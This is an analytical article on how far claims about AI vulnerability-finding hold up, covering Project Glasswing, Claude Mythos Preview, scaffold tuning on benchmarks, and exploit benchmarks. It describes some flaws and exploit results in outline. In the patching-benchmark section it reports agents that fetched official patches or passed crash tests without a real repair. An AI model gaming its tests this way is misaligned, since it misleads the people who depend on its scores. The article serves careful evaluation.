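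Even 8% is not the share of reports that were true, because many real flaws never get a CVE. Maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing anything, and curl's 36 ordinary bugs will not become CVEs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the scarcity of patches in May to how recent most reports were, fixes made without public notice, and maintainers who already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

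In the later figures, the fix rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. VulnCheck took its 217 from the public ledger, where Anthropic reveals details only after a delay, which may explain part of the gap between the two fix counts. Anthropic also lists 230 CVEs, while Garrity, who also searches advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, has found 442.

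Journalists can easily use the wrong denominator. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that "almost 13%" of 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, or 4,866, had reached the maintainers. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276, and 13% of the 37,966 candidates.

Garrity also asks how Anthropic's true-positive rate could rise to 94.2% while the ledger came to include about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The duplicates don't contradict the rate, because a flaw that someone else has also found is still real. But the withdrawn findings could mean the rate is too high. In the worst case, where all 419 were false and had passed outside review, the true rate would be 88%. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the reasons for the withdrawals.

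The exploitation figures are even weaker evidence that the findings were false. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded the first known exploitation of 495 vulnerabilities of all kinds, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that time. The 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is similar, so it doesn't suggest that they are more likely to be false than flaws found by people.

The two rates are not quite comparable either. Of the 495 vulnerabilities, 148 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw them exploited, while the AI-found flaws have had little time to be exploited. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that none of the big AI bug-hunting programmes ran for the whole half-year. Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes became public in May. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval for the AI-found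 flaws' exploitation rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be well below or above the general rate.

Exploitation also depends on what attackers choose to do. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published CVEs rose 45% from the previous half-year. Attackers apparently did not exploit more flaws just because more were available. And if defenders find and fix a flaw in time, the lack of attacks is a success. How much harm a flaw could do is a separate question, and the evidence there is less reassuring. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

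Low counts do show how little outsiders could confirm for themselves. In July, a reader could check 126 public CVEs but had to take Anthropic's word for most of the rest. Schneier (2026) objected to this sort of "trust us" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. The totals are still hard to interpret. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws have been verified through Glasswing. That is over three times the number of candidates on the dashboard, so it must include many flaws outside the dashboard's list of open-source findings.

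### Good reasons for silence

The best reason for withholding results is coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and publishes the details only after a patch is available or a deadline has passed. Publishing earlier would show attackers how to break into unpatched software. Because of this delay, public evidence of what an AI system has found will always lag behind what the system can do.

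The delay before flaws are disclosed is getting shorter. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws reported from January 1, 2027, and 45 days for all others. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The company argues that secrecy protects users less than it used to, because different models increasingly find the same bugs.

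Withholding findings after the deadline is harder to defend. In July, VulnCheck counted more than 150 findings that had passed the deadline in Anthropic's own policy. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious findings were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days before publication. Extra time may still be safer when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or needs a change to a shared technical standard.

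Coordinated disclosure protects the location and nature of a flaw, but it rarely requires a company to hide how many runs failed, how many configurations it tried or how many reports reviewers rejected. However, if a company names the 20 projects it searched and the 12 where it found nothing, attackers will know that the other eight have unpatched flaws. It can avoid this by reporting the numbers without the names.

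A company can even list individual findings without revealing them, as Anthropic does in its ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so they remain in the denominator. However, a hash does not show that a flaw is real, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records. The ledger also covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates.

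There are other fair reasons for not reporting some results. Glasswing's partners search their own products, and Anthropic can't publish flaws in a partner's unpatched code without putting that partner's customers at risk. Reviewers also need time, and nobody knows whether a candidate is a success or a failure until they have looked at it. Unreviewed candidates belong in a separate category, because counting them as confirmed would overstate the agent's skill and counting them as rejected would understate it.

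## How does adjusting a scaffold on the test tasks inflate its score?

Developers often improve a bug-finding agent by testing it on a benchmark. They run all the tasks and read the logs of the failed runs to look for causes, such as the agent spending its tokens on compiling the program or a filter throwing out correct reports. They change a prompt, a tool or the filter and run the benchmark again. If the score rises, they keep the change; otherwise they undo it and try another. After some weeks of this, they publish the last score.

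Repeatedly revising a scaffold to fix its failures is ordinary engineering, but here the developers have scored the agent on the same tasks they used to decide which changes to keep. Picking the best of several finished scaffolds also inflates a score, but in this loop the developers use the failures on those tasks to write each new version.

### Real improvement and fit to the tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and the developers make three changes to their scaffold. They give the agent a debugger, and it solves three more tasks. They notice that two failed tasks involve font libraries, so they add "check the length fields in font tables" to the prompt, and the agent solves both. They then reword the instructions, which has no real effect, but the agent solves two more tasks in that run by chance. The score has risen by seven tasks, or 17.5 percentage points.

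The debugger will probably help with other software too, but the font advice will help only with fonts, and the rewording will not help at all. A second run on the same 40 tasks would probably show that the rewording doesn't help, but not that the font advice helps only with fonts.

Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks can inflate its score a lot even if nobody writes advice for particular tasks, and the inflation can persist when the scaffold is rerun. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of a scaffold, each of which can solve half of all tasks of this kind. Each version either always solves a given task or never does, but different versions solve different tasks, so some will happen to suit the 40 benchmark tasks better than others. The best of the 20 will score about 65% on average, and anyone who reruns it on those tasks will get the same score, but it will solve only 50% of new tasks.

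Real versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 40 tasks, the choice of tasks adds variation with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. On average, the share of the winner's lead that carries over to new tasks is then:

3² / (3² + 7.9²) = 13%

The table shows how far the best of 20 versions would lead the average version, in percentage points.

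| Tasks in the benchmark | Lead on the benchmark | Lead on new tasks | Fit to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| 400 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,600 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

Tuning is worthwhile in every row, since the winning scaffold is better than average. But on a benchmark the size of CVE-Bench, with 40 tasks, most of the apparent gain would come from fitting the scaffold to the test tasks, while on one slightly larger than CyberGym, most of it would be real. Actual tuning could do better or worse than this, because an engineer who understands a failure makes better changes than chance would, but may also write rules that suit only the failed task.

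A coding agent can now run this loop automatically by reading the failure logs, editing the prompts and code, rerunning the benchmark and keeping whatever scores higher. If it tried 100 of the equally good versions instead of 20, the best would score about 70% instead of 65%. It might also add a rule for one particular task without anyone reading the change. The agent can just as easily test the top-scoring version on other tasks, if the developers have kept some aside.

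### Held-out tasks

Held-out tasks are ones that the developers never use for tuning and run only once, for the final score. In the example with equally good versions, the winner would average 50% on 40 held-out tasks. That estimate is unbiased because nobody chose the winner for its results on those tasks, but a single score would often be 8 points too high or too low.

Held-out tasks give less protection as the developers reuse them, because they become a second set of tuning tasks. Suppose the agent scores 48% on the held-out tasks, so the developers tune it for another week and run those tasks again. If they do this ten times without any real improvement and publish the best result, the expected published score is 62%.

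Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University warned in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets or none, and that agents took shortcuts as a result. They also argued that the held-out tasks should match how general the agent is claimed to be. CyberGym, for example, averages eight flaws per project. A random split would put flaws from the same project in both sets, so the held-out score would be weak evidence of how the agent performs on software its developers had never tuned on. Holding out whole projects would be a better test.

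Later benchmarks have made memorisation harder, but this does not prevent tuning. Shi and colleagues took SWE-Test's target paths from their own fuzzing runs, so models have no public answers to memorise. Developers can still tune a scaffold on the 60 tasks once they are public.

Reusing test data can do less harm than these calculations suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their progress against one set of data many times, while a separate set determined the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But most of those test sets were far larger than 40 tasks, so the contests are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

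### Hints

A hint gives the agent part of the answer, such as the class of bug, the file or the function. Leaving out irrelevant code is also a hint. Developers can add hints unintentionally during tuning, for example by writing "look for memory that the program uses after releasing it" after reading about the flaws the agent missed.

Hints can greatly change a result. When Heelan did less to narrow down the code, o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1%. A tester can measure such effects by running the same tasks with and without the hint, as Anthropic did with informed and blind trials in its study of logic bugs.

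### AISLE's small models

The best-known dispute about hints began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and publicised some of the flaws it had found. Within two days, AISLE published a test of small, cheap models on the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes isolating the function containing each flaw and giving it to eight models. Each model got a single query and no tools.

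One flaw was in the code that the FreeBSD operating system uses to share files over a network. A function there copies login data from a network packet into a buffer with 96 bytes free, without checking that the data fits. All eight models found this overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

Finding the OpenBSD SACK flaw was harder because it requires working out what happens when large sequence numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. The models' rankings also changed from task to task. Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning a company's advantage comes from how it selects code and checks the results.

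An obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the search for the models. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. The prompts also helped by including the fact that the FreeBSD data came from the network and, for the SACK flaw, a suggestion to think about wraparound. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The test also covered only reasoning about exploits, whereas Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw.

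A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability after FreeBSD had repaired the function. Fort ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions and published the results. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b got all six of its runs right.

At those rates, a report of a flaw multiplies the odds that one exists by only 1.5. If one function in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the models would produce about 6,700 false reports for every true one. Ordinary functions would probably cause fewer false alarms than a function that looks almost exactly like a known flawed one, but the test doesn't measure how many.

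Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection directly. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or just the function, with eight runs each for the same two flaws. In 80 runs on whole files, the models put the right function first in only three. In another 18, they mentioned it but put a different bug first. When they got only the FreeBSD function, three of the models identified the flaw in all 24 of their runs, and a fourth did so in seven of eight. (Semgrep's text and tables disagree about the fifth.)

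A model can do some of this narrowing itself. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a process in which the model divides a file into chunks and a separate agent examines each one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the SACK flaw in all three runs of this process, but in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, though the two companies' prompts and tools also differed. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in all three runs of Vidoc's process. People still chose the file. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, doesn't report how many false findings came from the other chunks.

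AISLE responded by searching code it had not selected by hand. *System Over Model* (Fort, 2026) describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews each finding in several rounds while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Fort's team ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The vulnerable function takes up about 58 of those lines, so isolating it in the first test had reduced the search by a factor of roughly 130,000. The full scan took ten hours and returned hundreds of findings. The team used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team was still investigating a memory error that Fort estimates is 26 years old. Model fees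 for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs totaled less than $100.

The scanner also traded some detection for fewer false alarms. Three models took part in both FreeBSD tests, with nine runs on each version of the code:

| Test | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated function | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, with nano-analyzer | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

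The second test counts only reports of this particular flaw, so it leaves out any other false findings in the file.

The reply answers a large part of the objection. The new bugs are the best evidence, because nobody could have tuned the prompts to unknown flaws. They are evidence that a system using small models can find new bugs when stronger assistants and people do the final review. They don't show that small models find as much as Mythos. Fort does not report that the scanner found the SACK flaw, and for a test on AISLE's 15 earlier OpenSSL discoveries, Fort chose the one that the models detected most reliably. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three public FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle. This count doesn't account for the companies' budgets or the hours their experts spent.

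### The same bugs with different instructions

AISLE's critics had to compare different companies' tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) instead reports a controlled experiment that changed one thing at a time, using 112 known bugs from 84 projects. The agent had to repair bugs, not find them, but benchmarks for finding bugs involve many of the same choices.

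The model was Claude Sonnet 4.0 throughout. A patch passed the crash test if the known proof of concept no longer triggered the flaw. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's developers had written for their own patch, which check that the program still behaves as intended. For example, an agent could stop a crash in one PHP function by rejecting mixed types of input, some of which PHP is supposed to accept. That patch would pass the crash test but fail the developers' test.

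| Bugs | Information added | Crash test passed | Developers' tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C and C++ | Build and test instructions | 72% → 92% | 28% → 36% |
| 62 in Go | Build and test instructions | 73% → 69% | 40% → 42% |
| 25 in Rust | Build and test instructions | 80% → 84% | 56% → 56% |
| 62 in Go | Proof of concept as readable code | 69% → 95% | 42% → 48% |
| 25 in C and C++ | Proof of concept as an input file | 92% → 92% | 36% → 36% |

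Le and colleagues attribute the results in the first three rows to how easily the agent could work out the build process itself. Go and Rust projects mostly use standard commands, while C and C++ projects vary widely. The explanation is plausible, but the 20-point rise is only five bugs, from one run per condition. If the two sets of runs were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

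The result for readable proofs of concept is much stronger. The agent passed the crash test on 16 more Go bugs, but it passed the developers' tests on only four more. Most of the gain therefore came from stopping the known crash without making the repair the developers wanted. The binary files may have added nothing because the agent already had a crash report showing where the fault was. The agent was also already passing 23 of the 25 crash tests, which left little room for improvement.

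Some set-ups let agents get the complete answer. In case studies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent searched the web and downloaded the official patch, another found a matching patch in the project's change history, and a third read the official patch in a folder that the testers had failed to lock. Removing only one of these routes is not enough. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes removing patches from the bug reports given to agents, but Le and colleagues found that the benchmark still included each project's full change history.

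Other faults made the agent look worse than it was. In one configuration, Claude Code silently tried to consult a second model before every command, and each failed call wasted about two minutes. In another case, the agent wrote a correct repair, but the scoring program recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. Fixing faults like these after reading the failures raises the score without fitting the agent to the test.

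SWE-Test also shows how much a real change to the set-up can affect scores. When agents could check how close an input came to the target, the average pass rate of seven models in Claude Code rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. Without this feedback, Kimi-K3 passed 25.0% of tasks and its predecessor Kimi-K2.6 passed 8.3%, but with it both passed 35.0%. Shi and colleagues also found that Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in its own developer's scaffold and none in Terminus 2.

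The gaps are probably not due to overfitting, because nothing suggests that anyone had tuned these scaffolds on SWE-Test. They show how much a developer can gain by adjusting a scaffold, so a tester who never adjusts one may badly underestimate a model. Shi and colleagues consider their comparison of scaffolds too small to generalise from.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Google's Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built for Project Zero, is an early example of a scaffold that produced large gains. They tested it on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In Meta's version, a model received a short program and had to reply with an input that exploited or crashed it, without first writing out any reasoning. No model had scored above 0.05 out of 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests or 0.24 on the advanced memory corruption tests.

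Naptime let the model explain its reasoning, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each run could take up to 16 steps, and the system checked the result automatically. The top scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one try | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Original prompt and a better crash detector, one try | – | 0.32 |
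| Original prompt, 20 tries | 0.20 | 0.42 (better detector) |
| Naptime, one try | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 tries | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Naptime, 20 tries, shortcut removed | – | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the scaffold. On memory corruption, a better crash detector doubled the single-try score, and Naptime then added only 0.04. Most of the remaining gain came with more tries.

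Part of that gain also came from a flaw in the benchmark. Some test programs contained a check that crashed them whenever they read an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended memory error. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score at 20 tries fell by 0.21 with Naptime and by 0.10 with the original prompt, which shows that the better scaffold had also made the model better at exploiting the flaw. They found the flaw by reading their own successful runs, and they published the lower scores too.

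The buffer overflow prompt originally did not mention that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that said so also raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 0.26 to 0.72 at 20 tries. This hint partly just explains the task, so the earlier score probably understated the model's ability. In real software, though, nobody can promise the agent that a vulnerability exists.

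Glazunov and Brand did not search extensively for the best settings, which limits the risk of overfitting. But they did not report scores on held-out tasks, so the benchmark results alone can't show how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, provides some evidence from real software.

Google Project Zero (2024) reported Big Sleep's first such discovery, an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests with the original prompt and 0.40 with a single Naptime run. The discovery suggests that the higher score was closer to the model's real ability and that Meta's set-up had understated it.

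Big Sleep also had a hint, because the team gave it recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it started from, so the hint gave it a starting point but not the answer. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. Even so, Google Project Zero judged that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The report does not give the number of runs or how many changes led nowhere, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

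Later finds also involved varying amounts of help. The Record reported in 2025 that Big Sleep had isolated a flaw using limited clues from Google's threat analysts about an attack in preparation. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes 20 more finds in programs such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. According to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, the agent found and reproduced each one without human intervention, and an expert reviewed the reports before Google sent them.

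By September 2026, Groß had counted 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Big Sleep had reported and that led to a fix. The general approach of giving a model tools and checking its results therefore also worked on real software. Google changed the models and the agent along the way, so it is unknown how much of the original rise in benchmark scores carried over to real software.

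### Live competitions as fresh tests

New hacking competitions offer tasks that no developer can have tuned on. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports how Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live capture-the-flag events. The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The scaffold was also minimal. The researchers either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short prompt asking for a full solution or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

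GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in one event, 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in the third, ahead of 90% to 93% of the teams. This is good evidence that its scores on older puzzles did not come only from memory or tuning. But Palisade did not run the same set-up on published puzzles, so we don't know how much its performance drops on new ones, if at all.

GPT-5 solved only 10 challenges across the three events, and its ranks depended on the other teams, which ranged from elite groups to teams that solved a single challenge. The simple set-up may also have limited the model's performance. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, the researchers showed it the error message and it corrected itself, but an agent with tools could have done that step without them. Reworr and colleagues analyse three solutions in detail, in which GPT-5 broke a signature scheme, cracked a layered encryption scheme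 and wrote a controller for a simulated power supply. These tasks are very different from searching a large program for an unknown flaw.

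## Did the claims for Claude Mythos Preview hold up?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic had made several claims about the model, but supporters who saw a turning point for computer security and critics who saw marketing often argued as if it had made only one. Later evidence supports some of the claims much better than others.

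### What Anthropic said in April

The table lists the main claims in the technical post that Carlini and colleagues published on the day of the announcement. An entry point is a place where a program takes in outside data, and hijacking a program means taking control of which instructions it runs.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence offered in April |
|---|---|---|
| The model found old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | Existence | Full technical descriptions |
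| It found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | Existence | One full example (FreeBSD), hashes for some others |
| It found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity | Existence, in bulk | Contractors' reviews of 198 reports |
| It produced working Firefox exploits 181 times, against 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Comparison | Counts of successes |
| With one run on each of about 7,000 entry points, it hijacked ten programs, against none for two earlier models | Rate and comparison | Counts of successes and runs |

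Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. In another test, they gave it 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The post describes two of these exploits, which the researchers chose as the best demonstrations of the model's abilities, but it also gives the overall counts.

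### The named flaws

The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD are real. The FFmpeg flaw is a good example of what the model can notice. FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos never have that many slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, so a real slice gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues say this flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

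The FreeBSD flaw is much more serious, because it lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine that shares files over a network in a certain way. It also drew the most hostile criticism. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that FreeBSD had published and patched the flaw on March 26, crediting Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" without naming the model. The blog's author suspected that the older Opus 4.6 had found the flaw, but later added that Carlini had confirmed by email that Mythos Preview found it.

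The blog's other argument is stronger. According to flyingpenguin, an outside project had Opus 4.6 write two working exploits for the flaw in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD announced it. The exploit alone is therefore poor evidence that Mythos Preview could do something older models could not. Carlini and colleagues reply that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw with no help after the first request. Opus 4.6 also started from a published flaw. The example fully supports the claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit a flaw on its own, but it is only weak evidence that the model is better at this than older ones.

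Outsiders have less evidence for the claim about every major operating system and browser. Mozilla's fixes confirm that the model found many flaws in Firefox, but Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, so the fixes don't show whether the model could exploit those flaws. In April, Anthropic published two hashes as evidence of browser exploits but withheld the details because nobody had patched the flaws yet.

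### Were the commitments opened?

The post contains 15 such hashes, each computed from a report or an exploit that Anthropic kept private. They cover browsers, Linux, FreeBSD, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and other targets. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so documents for flaws reported by April 7 were due by August 20.

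On July 17, all 15 were still only hashes. One of them was for a flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement, more than three months earlier. Whether Anthropic has opened any of them since is unconfirmed.

Anthropic may have since disclosed some of the flaws on its dashboard. By November, the dashboard listed a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and a certificate bypass in the cryptography library Botan. Both resemble flaws that the April post described without naming the software. But the dashboard uses a different kind of hash, computed from a differently structured record, so confirming the match would require the original documents, not just the hashes.

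Opening the hashes would prove that Anthropic had those documents in April, but 15 documents would be a small sample of thousands of flaws.

Anthropic's separate public ledger of findings was also slow to fill. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that the ledger omitted even the FreeBSD flaw and showed only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard by November.

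### From 198 reviews to thousands of flaws

The April claim of "thousands" of severe flaws was a projection from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, they had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

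The 198 reports were not a random sample. A second copy of the model had screened the reports for ones that were real and interesting, and Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the contractors. This selection is a bigger problem than the sample's size, since the 95% interval around the 89% figure is about 84% to 93%. That figure also measures agreement on severity, not the false-alarm rate, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many reports the contractors rejected as false.

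*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, objected mainly that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. They also noted that similar models which catch nearly every real bug tend to report flaws in repaired code too, as AISLE's small models did. Without the false-alarm rate, they argued, nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical.

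Anthropic published part of the answer on May 22. Its figures for open-source software show how the count shrinks as people check it:

| Stage | Findings | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 | – |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside firms | 1,752 | 100% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

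Of the checked findings, 9.4% were false, a low rate for this kind of work. But the model had also overrated the severity of many real flaws. If 62.4% of all 6,202 findings are confirmed as severe, there are nearly 3,900 severe flaws. April's 89% rate would have implied about 5,500.

The claim of thousands therefore looks like the right order of magnitude, though the April evidence made the severity ratings seem more reliable than they were. People had confirmed more than a thousand severe flaws within seven weeks of the announcement. Anthropic also reports that its partners found over ten thousand in their own software, but no outside firm has published a review of those.

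Anthropic's later figures on severity appear to restore the April result. By November, outside firms had given exactly the same rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. The average hides a large difference between the levels, which the counts on the dashboard reveal:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
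| Low | 34 | 79% |

When Claude rated a flaw critical, the firms agreed only slightly more than half the time. When they disagreed, they usually rated it "high". The weakest part of the claim was therefore the projection, made in April, of over a thousand critical flaws.

The 88.0% also covers only findings on the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger findings that Claude rated high or critical, 96% kept a high or critical rating after review. In May, only 69% of the findings that proved real did. The ratings may have improved, but flaws that the firms downgraded may also be less likely to reach the ledger, because Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe ones. The figures also combine findings from all of Anthropic's models.

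Schneier and Lie's question about unfiltered output is still unanswered. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Because the rest had not been reviewed, the share of real flaws among all candidates could in principle be anywhere from 16% to 99%.

Schneier and Lie also pointed out that language models do best on material like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, while medical devices, industrial controls and banking systems run on much more obscure code. The later figures don't address this doubt, because the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are mostly in widely used open-source software. A high rate of valid findings there is weak evidence of how well the model would do on the code in a heart monitor.

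### Turning flaws into exploits

The comparison of 181 exploits with 2 used Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Schneier and Lie mistakenly credit Mythos Preview with finding the flaws, and describe the result as 181 usable attacks. The test ran on a stand-in for part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. The 181 counts successful attempts, so many of the exploits may use the same flaw.

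Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts, but don't give an exact number for either model. If both had 500, the success rates would be 36% for Mythos Preview and 0.4% for Opus 4.6. If both had 250, they would be 72% and 0.8%. Either gap is too large to be plausibly explained by luck. The results therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview is much better at exploiting known flaws with some defences removed, but they don't show how well either model finds flaws.

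Two new benchmarks soon gave outsiders more evidence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench to run arbitrary code. Only one other model did this, on two flaws, using its developer's own scaffold. The score of 21 counts each flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in this way at least once in six runs, three on each of two versions of the test. But all the models had the same limit of 300 turns per run, which makes the comparison fair.

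Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Each run had a two-hour limit, with some of the usual defences turned off. If exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one are also counted, the scores rise to 226 and 36, and Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from about ten times to about six. Anthropic supported the development of both ExploitGym and ExploitBench and ran its own models on them, which is a reason for some caution. However, ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

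Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. The intervals overlap slightly, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was the better model.

One part of the index may also favour Mythos Preview unfairly. Epoch AI gives it 100% on SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). But the 100% seems to come from an updated version with only 12 contracts, on which each model had eight tries. If the other models' scores come from the full set, the index compares results from different tests. Mythos Preview also does better on the other benchmarks, so this probably affects the size of its lead more than whether it leads.

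Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the claim too. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the harder one, Cooling Tower, while every other model failed all ten. This result is stronger evidence because several rivals failed. A comparison with only one rival would be weak evidence, because if two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would go to the same model by luck about one time in five.

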